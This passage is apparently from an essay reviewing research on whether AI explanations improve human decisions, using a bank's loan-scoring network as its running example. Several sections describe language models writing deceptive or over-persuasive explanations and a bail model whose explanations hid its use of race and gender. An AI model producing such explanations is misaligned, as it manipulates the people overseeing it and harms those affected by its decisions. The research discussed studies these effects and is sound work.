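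Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked 731 participants to find the way out of mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind reliance on the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. A marked route does this because people can follow it and see whether it runs into a wall. An explanation that states the applicant's debt is useful to the loan officer in the same way, since comparing the figure with a bank statement takes a minute. A picture of which features raised the score gives the officer much less to check.

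### Do explanations improve decisions?

The best overall evidence comes from two meta-analyses. One of them, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

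Whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended on who was better to begin with. In one of the experiments, people worked in the same way on different tasks with an AI that was 73% accurate at each. They correctly classified 55% of hotel reviews as fake or genuine on their own and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone. With photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If they are right, a bank's officers need to be good judges of credit to supervise a network well, even when they are shown reasons for its decisions.

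Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, drew on 27 articles and found that people given AI advice with explanations did better than people without any help. Explanations added only a small gain over advice alone, in a comparison covering 7,706 participants. Whether the explanations listed important features, gave counterfactuals or showed similar cases made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

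In one of the more rigorous studies in the review of medical imaging, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a highlighted image. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

The evidence therefore suggests that explanations moderately increase people's trust in AI, but improve their decisions little, if at all, beyond what the AI's advice already achieves. Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people rely on the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. The encouraging results come mainly from tasks where the explanation gives people something they can check.

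### Explanations from language models

Most of these experiments tested older systems rather than language models, which generate explanations in fluent prose. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a simple formula, Jabbour and colleagues used image models from 2022, and Vaccaro and colleagues' collection ends just as language models were coming into wide use.

Fluent explanations seem to make overreliance on automated answers worse. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. When the model explained its answer, people relied on the answer more, whether it was correct or incorrect. Links to sources and explanations that contradicted themselves both reduced reliance on incorrect answers. Readers can check a source, or take a contradiction as a warning.

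Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how accurate language models were when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect how certain the model was, based on its internal probabilities, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations can therefore help people judge when to trust an answer, if they accurately convey how likely it is to be wrong.

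Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether news headlines were true, and had a language model write honest explanations for some and deceptive ones for others. The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than the honest ones did.

The models in these experiments were weaker than those of late 2026. As models improve, following them blindly does less harm on average. But people then have fewer chances to learn to recognise mistakes, and a stronger model can probably write a more convincing defence of the mistakes it still makes, so greater accuracy may not solve the problem.

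Simpler measures may do more than explanation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples for an invented disease with advice from a biased AI. Warnings reduced how much of the AI's bias people took on. A bank could tell its officers that 38% of the network's refusals in Group B are wrong, without explaining any of them.

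Measures that make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion may be unpopular. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several, such as having people decide first or wait for the suggestion to appear. These reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would reject them.

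### When an explanation raises trust regardless of accuracy

A convincing explanation is evidence that a system is sound only if a faulty system would be less likely to come with one. Probability theory makes this precise:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of a convincing explanation if the system is sound ÷ chance of one if it is faulty)

Suppose a loan officer thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that the network is working properly. If a sound network gets a convincing explanation 95% of the time and a faulty one only 19% of the time, a convincing explanation should raise the odds to 15 to 1. But a language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any decision. If sound and faulty networks both get convincing explanations 95% of the time, the odds should stay at 3 to 1. An officer who becomes more confident anyway is making a mistake that the bank caused.

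Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani found in 2020 that misleading explanations can increase people's trust in a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender, and showed explanations of it to 47 people with a background in law. Some of the explanations left out race and gender and mentioned correlated features instead. Participants who saw these were almost ten times as likely to trust the model as those who saw explanations that named race and gender. The misleading explanations matched the model's decisions nearly all the time, so a simple accuracy test would not have exposed them.

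This is wrong no matter how often the system errs, because people deciding whether to rely on something are entitled to decide on the evidence, and an explanation that is equally persuasive for good and bad systems gets their agreement without giving them any. A company can do this without intending to. If a bank tried ten styles of refusal letter and kept the one that led to the fewest complaints, it would probably end up with the most soothing letter, even if everyone involved was honest.

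The harm from mistakes also falls unfairly on applicants. The bank chooses the explanation, and it saves money when its officers stop disputing the network's recommendations and its applicants stop appealing. European credit rules let applicants ask for a human to review an automated assessment, but this protects them only if the reviewer is able to disagree. A reviewer who follows 95% of the wrong recommendations offers little protection, yet the bank can still say that a person checked every case.

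The same condition applies to trust in organisations. Kim and Routledge claim that a company earns trust by being ready to explain itself, but this holds only if being ready to do so is harder for a company with something to hide. It would be harder for such a bank if it had to let a regulator test its explanations against the network and pay compensation when a stated reason proved false. Most applicants will never run these tests or read the results, but they can still have good grounds for trusting the bank if someone independent runs the tests and has the power to act on the results.
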